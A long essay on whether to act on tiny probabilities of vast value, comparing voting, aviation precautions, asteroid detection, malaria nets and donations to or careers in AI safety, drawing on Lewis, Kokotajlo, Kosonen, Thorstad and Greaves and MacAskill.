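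The $500 figure holds only if you know which candidate is better. If you are only 60% sure, and the wrong choice would do as much harm as the right one would do good, the expected value falls to 20% of $500 (60% minus 40%), or $100. The same reasoning applies to a donation that might backfire.

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought the exact chance of a vote deciding an election didn't matter once it was below one in 10,000. Gelman disagrees, because one in a million and one in a billion lead to very different decisions. With $30 billion at stake, a vote is worth $30,000 at the first chance and $30 at the second.

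### Engine failures and pre-flight briefings

In 2022, Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, used aviation to argue that it is normal to act on chances of about one in a million. He puts the rate of jet engine failure at about one per 400,000 flight hours. A three-hour flight would then have about a one in 130,000 chance of a failure, slightly below the range of one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 that Lewis gives for a typical flight. Engine failures rarely bring an aircraft down. The most recent fatal crashes he could find from this cause were in the 1990s, and he considers one such crash per million flights a comfortable upper limit.

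Airlines take several precautions against engine failure. Their aircraft have more than one engine and can fly and land without one of them. Pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator, especially failures just after take-off, when they are most dangerous, and before each flight they plan how to respond to one. No single precaution matters much, because the others remain. A pilot who has missed a refresher course may still cope with an engine failure.

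Suppose that engine failure would bring down one flight in a million and that skipping the briefing would raise that risk by 1% (an invented figure). One briefing then has a one in 100 million chance of preventing a crash. With 150 people on board, it saves 0.0000015 lives on average. If we value a life at $10 million, roughly as US regulators do, that is worth $15, which is reasonable for a minute or two of the crew's time. The chance is smaller than an average voter's chance of deciding the 2008 election, but the briefing is worthwhile even with only a planeload of people at stake.

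Lewis thinks that a single piece of safety work often has only a small chance of preventing a disaster. Engineers design buildings so that one faulty part won't cause a collapse, and plausibly only about one building in a million collapses each year. One careful inspection therefore reduces the risk very little. If preventing a collapse often depended on a single inspector, that would be a sign of bad design.

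### The Spaceguard Survey

There are no past human extinctions to count, as there are plane crashes, but astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth. NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996 to find any on course to hit. By 2012 the survey had cost $71 million and had tracked over 90% of nearby asteroids at least 1 km across, and all those at least 10 km across in 99% of the sky.

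Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, estimate how much extinction risk the survey removed. They assume that the impact of an asteroid at least 10 km across would have a 1% chance of killing everyone. They also assume that advance warning would allow people to cut that risk by a twentieth, by deflecting the asteroid or by stocking bunkers with food. On these assumptions, the survey reduced the risk of extinction by at least $5 \times 10^{-16}$ for every $100 spent. The reduction from the whole $71 million is then

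$$710{,}000 \times 5 \times 10^{-16} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about one in 2.8 billion.

Whether this was a good way to spend $100 depends on how many lives extinction would prevent. Greaves and MacAskill compare it with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. On the lowest of their three estimates, $10^{14}$ future people, $100 spent on the survey saves 0.05 lives. On their main estimate of $10^{24}$, it saves 500 million. Further searching would achieve less, because the remaining chance of such an impact in the next century is about one in 150 million and finding the last large asteroids could cost $1.2 billion. Each $100 of that would save 300,000 lives on the main estimate but only 0.00003 on the lowest, so nets would be the better choice for anyone who accepts the lowest.

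The survey can also be justified by the present lives it might save, which these figures leave out. An impact that size could kill most people without ending the species. The assumptions above imply that the chance of such an impact is roughly one in 1.4 million per century. If it would kill nearly everyone now alive, and warning would save a twentieth of them, the survey saved about 300 present lives in expectation, at around $240,000 each. That is much more than malaria nets cost per life saved, but well within what rich countries pay for safety. A taxpayer can therefore support the survey without giving any weight to people who don't exist yet.

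### Lewis's one-in-a-million threshold

Lewis responds to people who think the risk they work on is only one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 and worry that they have fallen for Pascal's wager. He points out that people routinely guard against risks between one in 1,000 and one in a million, and usually consider this prudent. Anyone who refuses on principle to act on a one-in-a-million chance must also give up most of the case for voting as a form of charity. Lower odds make a project proportionally less promising, but he sees no reason to dismiss it without further consideration unless they fall below one in a million.

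He doesn't claim that the same reasoning works however small the chance. He thinks a one in 100 chance is definitely not Pascalian, a one in 10 billion chance reasonably might be, and a chance of $10^{-60}$ may call for something different. He also accepts that people may be too cautious about flying or put too much effort into politics. If so, he thinks the problem is that the costs outweigh the benefits, not that the chance is small.

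Lewis doesn't always use the same kind of probability in his examples, though. He puts the baseline risk of an impact from a "planet killer" asteroid at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and observes that most people are glad somebody is watching for these asteroids. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, the entire survey reduced the risk of extinction by one in 2.8 billion, which is far below Lewis's threshold. The survey comes closer as a way to save lives in an impact that leaves survivors, where the chance that its warning makes a difference is about one in 28 million. An average vote in a US presidential election is also below the threshold.

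Lewis himself raises another difficulty with the threshold. His example is crossing a road in Britain without looking. He assumes about 2,000 injuries a year among 70 million people who each cross once a day, and guesses that not looking makes an injury 100 times more likely. The added risk is about 8 in a million per crossing, but someone who crossed this way every day for 60 years would have roughly a one in six chance of being injured. You could also divide a single crossing into a hundred steps, each with a risk below one in a million, and conclude at every step that looking wasn't worth it.

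Under a rule that ignores tiny chances, dividing a precaution into small enough parts makes each part look negligible, even when the whole precaution is obviously worth taking. The same can happen when outcomes are divided. A donation to a malaria charity has a decent chance of saving somebody, but an extremely small chance of saving any particular child. Someone following the rule who considered each child separately would ignore all of these chances. Kokotajlo suggests grouping together outcomes of equal value, though he expects other problems to remain.

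Lewis's own solution is to treat a chance as respectable if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up. This test depends heavily on what counts as reasonable, because acts can be grouped together as well as divided. If a million people each pay the mugger, success doesn't become a million times more likely, because every payment fails if he is lying. Road crossings are different because each carries a separate risk, and these risks add up over a lifetime. Donations to AI safety could resemble either case. If they fund different projects that might each help, their chances of success could add up, but if they all depend on the same mistaken idea, they will all fail.

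### Kokotajlo's comparison with ordinary behaviour

Kokotajlo argues, without proposing a threshold, that rules which rule out long-shot altruism tend to rule out everyday behaviour too. His figures for road deaths imply that a seatbelt has about a one in a million chance of saving your life on a 100-mile drive, and he estimates that a single vote has about a one in 10 million chance of deciding a US presidential election. Engineers spend years on reactor designs that lower the yearly chance of core damage from about one in 100,000 to one in 10 million. He argues that work on AI safety has odds in the same range, so a rule that dismisses it will be hard to reconcile with these practices.

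Someone who discounts small chances can still justify some of these acts by considering the whole habit. For a person who drives 10,000 miles a year, the chance of benefiting from a seatbelt is one in 10,000 per year and about one in 200 over 50 years. But someone who votes in 15 presidential elections, with a one in 60 million chance of deciding each, has only a one in 4 million chance of ever deciding one. If she ignores chances below one in a million, she needs another reason to vote.

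Other people try to avoid Pascal's mugging by limiting how good an outcome can be. Kokotajlo replies that a limit low enough to rule out work on existential risk will usually make an election seem less important too. He says it would be suspiciously convenient if helping ten billion people were almost ten billion times better than helping one, while helping $10^{40}$ people were only about a trillion times better. If the value of extra lives instead declines gradually, the decline has to start well before the total reaches the present population, which makes a policy affecting 300 million people worth less than it seemed.

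This argument depends on the odds. Kokotajlo grants that if the real chance of success were many orders of magnitude lower, say around $10^{-20}$, a rule could reject AI safety work without also rejecting seatbelts and voting. He treats this as a factual dispute about probabilities, which philosophy won't settle. That seems right, but then the comparison can't reassure a donor who has no idea what her odds are. She would need some reason to think they are closer to a voter's than to the mugger's.

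### Well-grounded chances

The philosopher Richard Chappell, responding to Lewis, suggested that small chances are acceptable if they are either not ridiculously tiny or well grounded in evidence. If an election affected a trillion people and your chance of deciding it were one in a trillion, voting would be as worthwhile as in a smaller election, and we would understand equally well where the number came from. Similarly, if thorough astronomical observations showed that a new tracking programme had a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, Chappell would take that number at face value. He calls a tiny probability Pascalian when somebody has more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

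The probability of an event can be well grounded even if the event has never happened. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) uses forecasting models to estimate the chance of a decisive vote. No US presidential election has come down to a single vote, but past elections show how far results tend to stray from forecasts, and a tie is one of the results in the middle of that range. Estimates still vary. For a vote in Pennsylvania in 2024, one calculation based on Nate Silver's forecast gave one in 3.4 million, while another analyst got one in 874,000. This roughly fourfold difference would rarely change anyone's mind about voting.

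The asteroid estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on assumptions. Observations support the rate of impacts, but the 1% chance that an impact kills everyone and the one-twentieth reduction in that risk from advance warning are both assumed. Greaves and MacAskill think these figures are conservative. If the chance is 0.01% rather than 1%, the survey reduced extinction risk by only one-hundredth as much as estimated.

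The evidence about AI is much weaker, since there are no past cases to count. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide estimates of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, and they rely on expert judgement instead. A gift to AI safety therefore fails Chappell's test of grounding. It could still pass his other test if its chance of success isn't ridiculously tiny, but the donor has no grounded estimate of that chance, so she can't know whether it passes.

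Lewis shares some of Chappell's intuition. Estimating the risk of a new technology takes more extrapolation than estimating the risk of crossing a road, for which there are accident figures. But he would rather adjust a poorly grounded probability than apply a separate rule to it. He thinks someone who finds AI risk outlandish should lower her estimate, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and then act on it as she would on any other probability. This is close to Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment, which Chappell also expects would drastically shrink most invented numbers.

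Lewis's approach has the advantage of not treating a possible benefit as zero when data is missing. Its weakness is that the donor has no track record from which to judge how far to lower her estimate. If she starts at one in a million and can't say whether to divide by ten or by 10,000, the discount is as much a guess as the original number.

### What the act costs and why people do it

Voting takes perhaps an hour, and fastening a seatbelt takes a second. If an hour is worth $20 and the chance of deciding an election is one in 60 million, voting is worthwhile when the result matters by at least $1.2 billion, or about $4 per American. At the same odds, a $1,000 donation is worthwhile only if the stake is fifty times as large. Skipping a seatbelt frees only a second, but the donor could instead spend the $1,000 on malaria nets, which would save about a quarter of a life at Greaves and MacAskill's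 figure of $4,000 per life.

Kokotajlo answers that reactor safety takes thousands of hours of work and a lot of money. This shows that large efforts can be sensible when the odds are low, but the engineers draw salaries and the electricity company spreads the cost over all its customers. Someone who gives away a large part of her income, or leaves a better-paid job to work on AI, bears much more of the cost herself.

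People may also vote for reasons other than deciding the result. In Salon, Gelman agrees with a critic that nobody needs a theory of rational choice to justify voting, and says he makes his argument because prominent economists tell people that voting is irrational. In an essay for the American Statistical Association, he adds that voters in safe states can still affect close local races and the national popular vote, which bears on the winner's claim to a mandate. One reader of his blog votes in a safe state to help show that the result is beyond doubt. Others see voting as a duty or a form of cooperation, since everyone would be worse off if all the reasonable people stayed at home.

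Voter turnout is poor evidence that people accept bets at one in 60 million, because people may vote to show support for a cause. Pilots' engine-failure drills are better evidence that people act on small chances, since pilots don't have that motive for doing them.

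## A $10,000 donation to AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill roughly estimate that a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in 10 billion, which is about the chance that a fair coin lands tails 33 times in a row. They start from the risk over the whole century and scale it down to what one donor can afford, since nobody can measure how much a donation reduces the risk.

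### Where the estimate comes from

The baseline risk in the estimate comes from expert opinion. Grace and colleagues' 2018 survey of 352 AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI. Greaves and MacAskill cut this to 0.1% over the coming century, which they call highly conservative. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. No survey or experiment stands behind that 1%, which is their own judgement. Together the two figures give

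$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 10^{-5}$$

or one in 100,000 for $1 billion. A gift of $10,000 is one hundred-thousandth of that sum, so its share is

$$10^{-5} \times \frac{10{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-10}$$

The second calculation assumes that a small gift achieves its proportional share of what a large one would. This can be true on average even though $10,000 doesn't pay for a researcher. If a charity hires one more researcher for every $200,000 it raises (an invented figure), a $10,000 gift has about a one in 20 chance of triggering a hire, so on average it buys a twentieth of a researcher. Greaves and MacAskill think a small gift probably achieves more than its share, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first and each later dollar buys less.

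In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen (2022) compares three ways an imaginary donor, Shivani, could spend $10,000: on AI safety, on preventing pandemics or on finding asteroids. For pandemics, Kosonen assumes that the risk of extinction this century is one in 22,000 and that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would remove 1% of that risk. For asteroids, she uses the cost of finding the last large ones.

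| Cause | Risk of catastrophe this century | Spending and share of the risk it removes | Reduction from $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion removes 1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 22,000 | $250 billion removes 1% | 1 in 50 trillion |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 15 billion | $1.2 billion removes 5% | 1 in 33,000 trillion |

AI safety looks about 5,000 times better than pandemic prevention here, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The pandemic figure is for strengthening ordinary healthcare, priced at the top of the expected range, while the AI figure is for spending carefully targeted at the worst outcomes. Most of the gap comes from the estimated cost of removing 1% of the risk, which is a guess for AI.

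### How much has to be at stake

Shivani's alternative is to buy malaria nets, which at $4,000 per life would save 2.5 lives. If she counts only the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive, and an AI catastrophe would kill them all, simple arithmetic on the figures above gives

$$10^{-10} \times 8.3 \times 10^{9} \approx 0.8 \text{ lives}$$

so nets are about three times as good. But the answer changes with the baseline. If the risk is 5% and $1 billion still removes 1% of it, her gift saves about 40 present lives, or 16 times as many as nets. The two options are equal at a baseline of 0.3%.

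These sums slightly favor AI safety. The survey's 5% had no deadline and included extremely bad outcomes in which not everybody dies. If a catastrophe came in 2090, many people alive today would already have died. Nets mostly protect small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Still, a donor who thinks the risk in the next few decades is a few per cent, and who accepts the 1%, can prefer AI safety without giving any weight to future generations, so her reason for giving doesn't depend on an enormous payoff.

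At a baseline of 0.1%, she does have to count some future people. A one in 10 billion reduction in risk matches nets only if at least 25 billion lives are at stake, three times the present population. To work out how long humanity would have to last to supply them, Kosonen leaves out everyone who lives in the next 100 years and assumes a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years. About 137 million people are then born each year, so 25 billion lives take 182 years. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, humanity can expect at least 182 years beyond the next century as long as its expected survival from today is at least 265 years.

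A donation to AI safety matches nets if humanity can expect to survive for 265 years, which corresponds to a yearly extinction risk of 0.38%, or about 31% per century. At this level of risk, the next 2,000 years contribute 264 of the 265 expected years, so the result doesn't depend on a small chance that humanity lasts for millions of years. Pandemic prevention matches nets only if humanity can expect to survive for about 900,000 years, and asteroid detection only if it can expect to survive for 600 million.

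Someone could object that a person who never exists hasn't lost anything. On views like this, which philosophers call person-affecting, extinction is bad for the people it kills but not for those it prevents from existing. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI catastrophe need not shrink the population. An AI system, or a dictator using AI, might take control of a civilisation that lasts a very long time, and AI safety work would then affect how well people live rather than whether they exist. This reply helps only a donor who thinks such a takeover is likely enough, and it doesn't address the risk of extinction.

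### Thorstad's doubts about the stakes and the inputs

Thorstad's point about background risk, that a species in constant danger won't last long, also shrinks the stakes here. Kosonen sets out the simple model behind it. If every century is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r*, then removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth

$$f \times v$$

which can never exceed the value of one century. At her population figures, a century is worth about 14 billion lives. Suppose the total risk from all causes is one in six per century, as Toby Ord estimates for this one. A reduction of one in 10 billion removes about one part in 1.7 billion of that risk, so the gift is worth about eight lives. Without the model, and with the $10^{14}$ future lives in Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate, it would have been worth 10,000. Thorstad's objection therefore takes away nearly all the gift's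 supposed value, but what remains is still about three times as good as nets.

A defender of the larger numbers has to say that we live in a "time of perils" after which the risk falls. According to Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the most ambitious versions of this hypothesis require existential risk to be very high now, perhaps 10–20% this century, to fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then to stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years.

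Some longtermists answer that the hypothesis needn't be probable, since even a 1% chance of such a future makes the expected stakes vast. Thorstad calls this reply the nontrivial probability gambit and objects that it assigns the 1% without new evidence. Anyone can invent a future with huge stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone yet to be born is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below $10^{-100}$. Most of the countless detailed stories about the far future exclude each other, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities, and anyone who assigns 1% to one of them has to argue for it.

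Richard Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example of the gambit, replied in the comments that he had only been explaining how expected value works. Thorstad had called the case for the time of perils inconclusive, and Chappell argued that an inconclusive hypothesis can easily have a 1% chance of being true. He also finds the time of perils far more credible than the carols. Chappell is right that "inconclusive" doesn't mean "negligible", but the 1% figure still needs an argument.

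Much of that dispute doesn't affect Shivani's case, because her gift saves more lives than bed nets even in the simple model, which assumes no time of perils. But the same complaint applies to her other inputs. The 0.1% baseline risk is fairly safe, since even the sceptical forecasters in the 2023 adversarial collaboration gave 0.12%. The claim that $1 billion removes 1% of that risk has no such support. If it removes only 0.1%, her gift saves 0.8 lives instead of eight, which is fewer than the same money would save if spent on nets.

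Thorstad's wider strategy is to make many objections that each cut the value of longtermist giving by a factor of ten or a hundred. How many such cuts a gift can take and still beat nets depends on its initial estimated value. A gift valued at 10,000 lives is 4,000 times as good as nets, so four tenfold discounts would make it worse. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of $10^{24}$ future people, the gift would still be better after 13 tenfold discounts, but that estimate relies on space settlement, which is one of the possibilities in dispute.

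Greaves and MacAskill give an example of inputs that would defeat their argument. If the baseline risk were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, $10,000 would save a tenth of a life in expectation, even with $10^{14}$ future people. They consider these inputs unreasonable but admit that the question is contentious. The baseline does look too low for anyone who takes the surveys at all seriously. It is harder to say why the assumed effect of $1 billion is unreasonable, since nobody has a record of catastrophes averted per billion dollars.

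### The thresholds of Buffon, Condorcet and Monton

Even a donor who trusts every input might think that a one in 10 billion chance is too small to act on. Proposed cutoffs for ignoring small probabilities vary widely. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable people don't worry about. His contemporary, the mathematician Condorcet, chose one in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, because he thought no one would worry about that difference. Bradley Monton's threshold is about one in 2 quadrillion because he treats 50 tails in a row as something that won't happen.

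Shivani's chance is about 70,000 times smaller than Condorcet's threshold and a million times smaller than Buffon's, but 200,000 times larger than Monton's. If the chance grows in proportion to the donation, a donor would need to give $690 million to reach Condorcet's threshold and $10 billion to reach Buffon's. Monton would take the AI and pandemic gifts into account but ignore the asteroid one.

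None of these thresholds has much authority. Monton himself says the choice is subjective within reason, and Buffon's and Condorcet's arguments show only which risks people fail to worry about. A man of 56 may ignore the risk of dying today because he can't do much about it, but he might well take a pill that removed the risk if it cost a penny.

A reader of Kosonen's interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives a more everyday reason to have some threshold below which probabilities are ignored. As a child, this reader believed that accidentally breaking an atom would set off a nuclear explosion. Without a habit of dismissing remote possibilities, the reader would probably have put a lot of effort into not moving. People are bad at estimating very small probabilities, so ignoring them can be a sensible rule of thumb. Like Clatterbuck's case for rounding down, this argument doesn't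 apply to a small chance that is well understood.

Greaves and MacAskill have doubts about individual donors as well. They think a one in 100,000 chance is plainly worth taking when a society spends $1 billion, but they can't find an everyday decision that people base on a chance of one in 10 billion. Their closest example is wearing a seatbelt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they suspect that people buckle up for other reasons. They still lean towards trusting the calculation, because they consider intuitions about very low probabilities unreliable. Lewis, too, thought a chance this small might be Pascalian.

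### The No Difference Argument

Someone who ignores probabilities below a threshold can dismiss the gift only by applying that threshold to the chance that Shivani changes the outcome, since the chance of an AI catastrophe is too high to ignore. Kosonen calls this the No Difference Argument: one person is so unlikely to affect whether an existential catastrophe occurs that they should ignore the possibility. In the interview, Kosonen calls it the strongest of the three arguments from small probabilities against longtermism that she considers.

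She turns it into a decision rule by dividing the possible states of the world into three.

| | Doom regardless | Doom unless she gives | No doom regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.001 | 0.0000000001 | about 0.999 |
| If she gives to AI safety | catastrophe | no catastrophe | no catastrophe |
| If she does nothing | catastrophe | catastrophe | no catastrophe |

Under State Discounting, you ignore every state whose probability is below your threshold, calculate expected values as if one of the remaining states will occur, and return to the ignored states only to break ties. If Shivani's threshold is above one in 10 billion, she ignores the middle column. In the other two, giving to AI safety has the same result as doing nothing, so the ignored state can only break the tie between them. Kosonen assumes for simplicity that $10,000 of nets saves two lives for certain, so there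 is no improbable state to ignore and buying nets is clearly better than doing nothing. Shivani should therefore buy nets, however many future lives an AI catastrophe would destroy.

The table leaves out the chance that the gift causes a catastrophe. A State Discounter would ignore this chance too, but someone who maximises expected value has to subtract it from the one in 10 billion.

### Kosonen's objections to State Discounting

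The three columns are a choice, even if they look natural. As with the malaria charity and the particular children it might save, a fine enough division gives every possibility a negligible probability. Dividing the world by whether Shivani affects an AI catastrophe, whatever form it takes, gives the result that the No Difference Argument requires, but Kosonen sees no reason to treat that division as special.

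A less arbitrary method is to group states by how much is gained or lost in them. But AI catastrophes would differ in how bad they are, so the middle column would split into many small ones. A donor might then ignore a good overall chance of preventing a catastrophe because she is unlikely to prevent one of any particular severity.

Grouping states by value also leads to a stranger problem. In Kosonen's example, the Earth will be habitable for another billion years, and either of two space programmes might let humanity survive longer than that. The programmes cost the same, and their results depend on which of several events happens.

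| | Event A (3%) | Event B (1%) | Event C (1%) | None of these (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 2 billion years | 5 billion years | 5 billion years | 1 billion years |
| Programme 2 | 2 billion years | 2 billion years | 5 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 does better than Programme 2 if B happens and at least as well otherwise, so any sensible rule should rank it higher. Suppose you ignore probabilities below a threshold just above 2% (far too high, but it keeps the numbers simple). You compare each programme with doing nothing and group together the events that lead to the same gain. You ignore Programme 1's 2% chance of 5 billion years, which leaves an expected lifespan of about 1.03 billion years before subtracting the cost. You also ignore Programme 2's 1% chance of 5 billion years, but its chance of 2 billion years is 4% instead of 3%, so its expected lifespan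 is about 1.04 billion years. You therefore choose Programme 2, the worse programme, because Programme 1's better result in event B moves that event into a group too improbable to count.

This violates dominance, the principle that you shouldn't choose an option that is never better and sometimes worse than another. Kosonen finds that other ways of comparing the options either violate dominance too or produce circular preferences.

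This is a serious problem for State Discounting as a general theory of rational choice. It is less damaging for a donor who never meant to group states by value and only wants to know whether her gift will matter. Kosonen concedes that some better way of dividing states might exist. Until somebody finds it, though, that donor is relying on a division that she has chosen because of the answer it gives. (Kosonen also objects that people who all reason like this could together fail to stop a preventable disaster.)

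A person who dislikes long shots could instead ignore extreme outcomes. Under Tail Discounting, you rank all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small amount of probability at each end. Near-term extinction probably isn't in either ignored part. Many people think there is a real chance that the future will be good, and also a real chance that human and animal suffering will make it worse than nothing. If so, a small reduction in extinction risk keeps its value. Tail Discounting may remove the chance of space settlement or digital minds, but on Kosonen's figures the case for AI safety doesn't depend on either, because 265 years on Earth is enough. Shivani can therefore ignore those possibilities and still give to AI safety.

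### Wanting to be the one who made a difference

Some donors prefer nets for a reason that doesn't involve a threshold. They would be unhappy to learn at the end of their lives that their own money almost certainly did no good. If $10,000 spent on nets prevents 2.5 deaths on average, and each is roughly independent, the donation has about a 92% chance of preventing at least one death, compared with a one in 10 billion chance that the same donation to AI safety makes a difference.

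This attitude is a form of risk aversion about the difference that you make. Suppose Shivani values her contribution by the square root of the number of lives it saves, so that saving four people counts twice as much as saving one. Two and a half lives from nets then count for about 1.6. A one in 10 billion chance of saving 8.3 billion people counts for

$$10^{-10} \times \sqrt{8.3 \times 10^9} \approx 0.000009$$

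Raising the baseline to 5% multiplies this by 50, but it is still thousands of times smaller than the value of nets. At the original baseline, the options would be equal only if the catastrophe meant the loss of about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ lives. A donor like this can accept every input in Greaves and MacAskill's estimate and still reasonably conclude that nets suit her better.

If she is instead risk-averse about how the world turns out, she has extra reason to pay for making a catastrophe less likely, because that is the outcome she most wants to avoid. Greaves and MacAskill think an altruist should care about the world in this way, and they make a similar point about unclear odds. Suppose you will win $100 if somebody draws a red ball from an urn that holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. You may add a free bet that pays $100 on black, either from the same urn or from another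 that you know is half black. The second urn gives the added bet clearer odds, but betting on black from the first guarantees you $100 whichever colour comes out. In the same way, a gift with very uncertain effects may leave the world's prospects no more uncertain than they already were.

Their argument is convincing for a donor whose only aim is to help other people, because a child who survives gains nothing from Shivani having been the cause. It doesn't show that she is wrong to want something for herself as well. Many people choose jobs partly so that they can see the results, and few would call that irrational. Asking for visible results also makes it harder for charities to raise money using invented probabilities.

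### What the next $10,000 buys now

Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply a cost of $100 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. More recent estimates are much lower. An informal calculation from 2026 gives about $1.2 million for the same reduction through AI safety work, and the median in some earlier papers was $2.5 million, even after the field had spent $3 billion. Rethink Priorities has used a funding bar of $500 million for each hundredth of a percentage point, or $5 million for one in a million. At these three prices, $10,000 would reduce the risk by one in 120 million, one in 250 million or one in 500 million. Counting only people now alive, that would save an expected 17 to 70 lives.

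A higher estimate of the risk from AI could account for the whole difference in price, so the lower prices don't show that anyone has found better evidence about how much donations reduce that risk. Greaves and MacAskill meant their figure as a lower bound. If you keep their assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, but raise the baseline risk from 0.1% to 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, the price falls to $1 million.

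Funding for the field has changed more clearly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on these risks, and it spent under $30 million a year on them. Now called Coefficient Giving, it gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025, according to a list of funders published by Manifund, a charitable grants platform. The list puts its 2026 giving at $1 billion. Longview Philanthropy is due to go from $60 million to $200 million, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million.

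The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* warns that some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another, though not enough to change the overall picture. Several of the 2026 figures are also guesses. For example, the OpenAI Foundation has announced a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes, and the bulletin's notes estimate how much of it will go to AI safety.

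An extra dollar usually achieves less as total funding grows, because funders have already paid for the best projects they could find. In a common simple model, each doubling of spending achieves the same amount, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. On that model, a dollar in 2026 does about a third as much as one in 2025, and about one two-hundredth as much as one in 2017. The model may exaggerate this decline, because a larger field has more people who can turn money into useful work, and researchers can now study dangerous behaviour in AI systems that didn't exist in 2017. But a donor who relies on an old estimate of how neglected AI safety is will probably expect too much from her gift.

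A large funder can also change what a small gift pays for. Suppose Shivani gives $10,000 to a research group that Coefficient would otherwise have funded in full. Coefficient then gives the group $10,000 less and spends the money on the next project on its list. The group is no better off, and the effect of Shivani's gift is whatever that next project achieves. Her gift still does almost as much good as she intended if that project is nearly as good as the group's work, but far less if Coefficient has run out of good ideas.

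Still more money may be coming. TNW reports a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could together give away about $37 billion a year across all causes. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model posted on an online forum, estimates that $6.84 billion a year of this would go to strictly defined AI safety, with a jump in 2028. Nearly all of that money depends on what shares in the two companies are worth and on whether their owners keep their promises to donate. If it does arrive, AI safety funding will be scarcer over the next couple of years than afterwards, which favours giving soon, especially to projects that would help later funders spend well.

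The new money also leaves funding gaps because of where it comes from. TNW notes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. A watchdog that criticises OpenAI or Anthropic might prefer not to rely on donations from their shareholders, so $10,000 from someone with no stake in either company could be worth more to it than the same sum from a large funder.

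Finding such a gap takes knowledge that most donors don't have. In the 2025 discussion *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, participants explained why the field has no equivalent of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that recommends malaria nets. Longview advises donors and uses cost-effectiveness estimates, but its service is for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year. Shivani would have to trust a fund or do the research herself.

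How much this matters depends on her starting estimate. Suppose new money has made her gift a tenth as effective. At the 2026 price of $1.2 million, her reduction in risk falls to one in 1.2 billion, which still saves about seven of the people now alive and does more good than the nets. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate falls from one in 10 billion to one in 100 billion, which saves less than a tenth of a life, and 250 billion lives would have to be at stake for AI safety to do as much good as the nets.

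## A career in AI safety research

Some people give AI safety their working lives instead of their money. In 2015, the year of the dispute over Matthews's article, Robert Wiblin argued that these people have a real chance of affecting the outcome, and he set out what one of them might believe. There is a 10% chance that humanity creates a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, within 100 years. There is a 30% chance that people can solve the safety problem by working on it harder and earlier. A team of five suitable people who start now and continue for their whole working lives would contribute 1% of that 30%. The team's chance of making the difference is then

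$$0.1 \times 0.3 \times 0.01 = 0.0003$$

or 0.03%. Each member's share is 0.006 percentage points, about one in 17,000.

Wiblin chose these numbers for illustration. He said it would be reasonable to call them far too optimistic, and he wanted critics to dispute them instead of talking about Pascal's mugging. Taken at face value, a one in 17,000 chance of solving a safety problem that would otherwise kill everyone now alive saves about 500,000 lives in expectation, not counting future generations. But someone who thinks an unsolved problem would lead to catastrophe only one time in ten would put the chance of averting catastrophe at one in 170,000.

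Halving any of the three inputs halves the result, but some are much more uncertain than others. The 10% could rise at most tenfold and the 30% just over threefold, whereas the team's 1% could be a thousand times too high without anybody noticing. Wiblin's only check on the 1% was that five people would have added 20% to the effort in 2015, which implies about 25 people were working on the problem then. Expecting 20% more effort to bring 1% of the available benefit seems modest only if research helps at all. Wiblin thought the problem might turn out to be imaginary, fairly easy, almost impossible, or a close call that depends on how hard people work and how soon they start. An extra researcher matters mostly if it is a close call, and he didn't think anyone had a good idea yet whether it was.

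### How many people already do the work

The field is now far larger. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) uses a September 2025 count of about 600 people in technical safety work and 500 in policy and other non-technical work. That count covers organisations known for AI safety, so it misses many academics. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" of people working on misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI.

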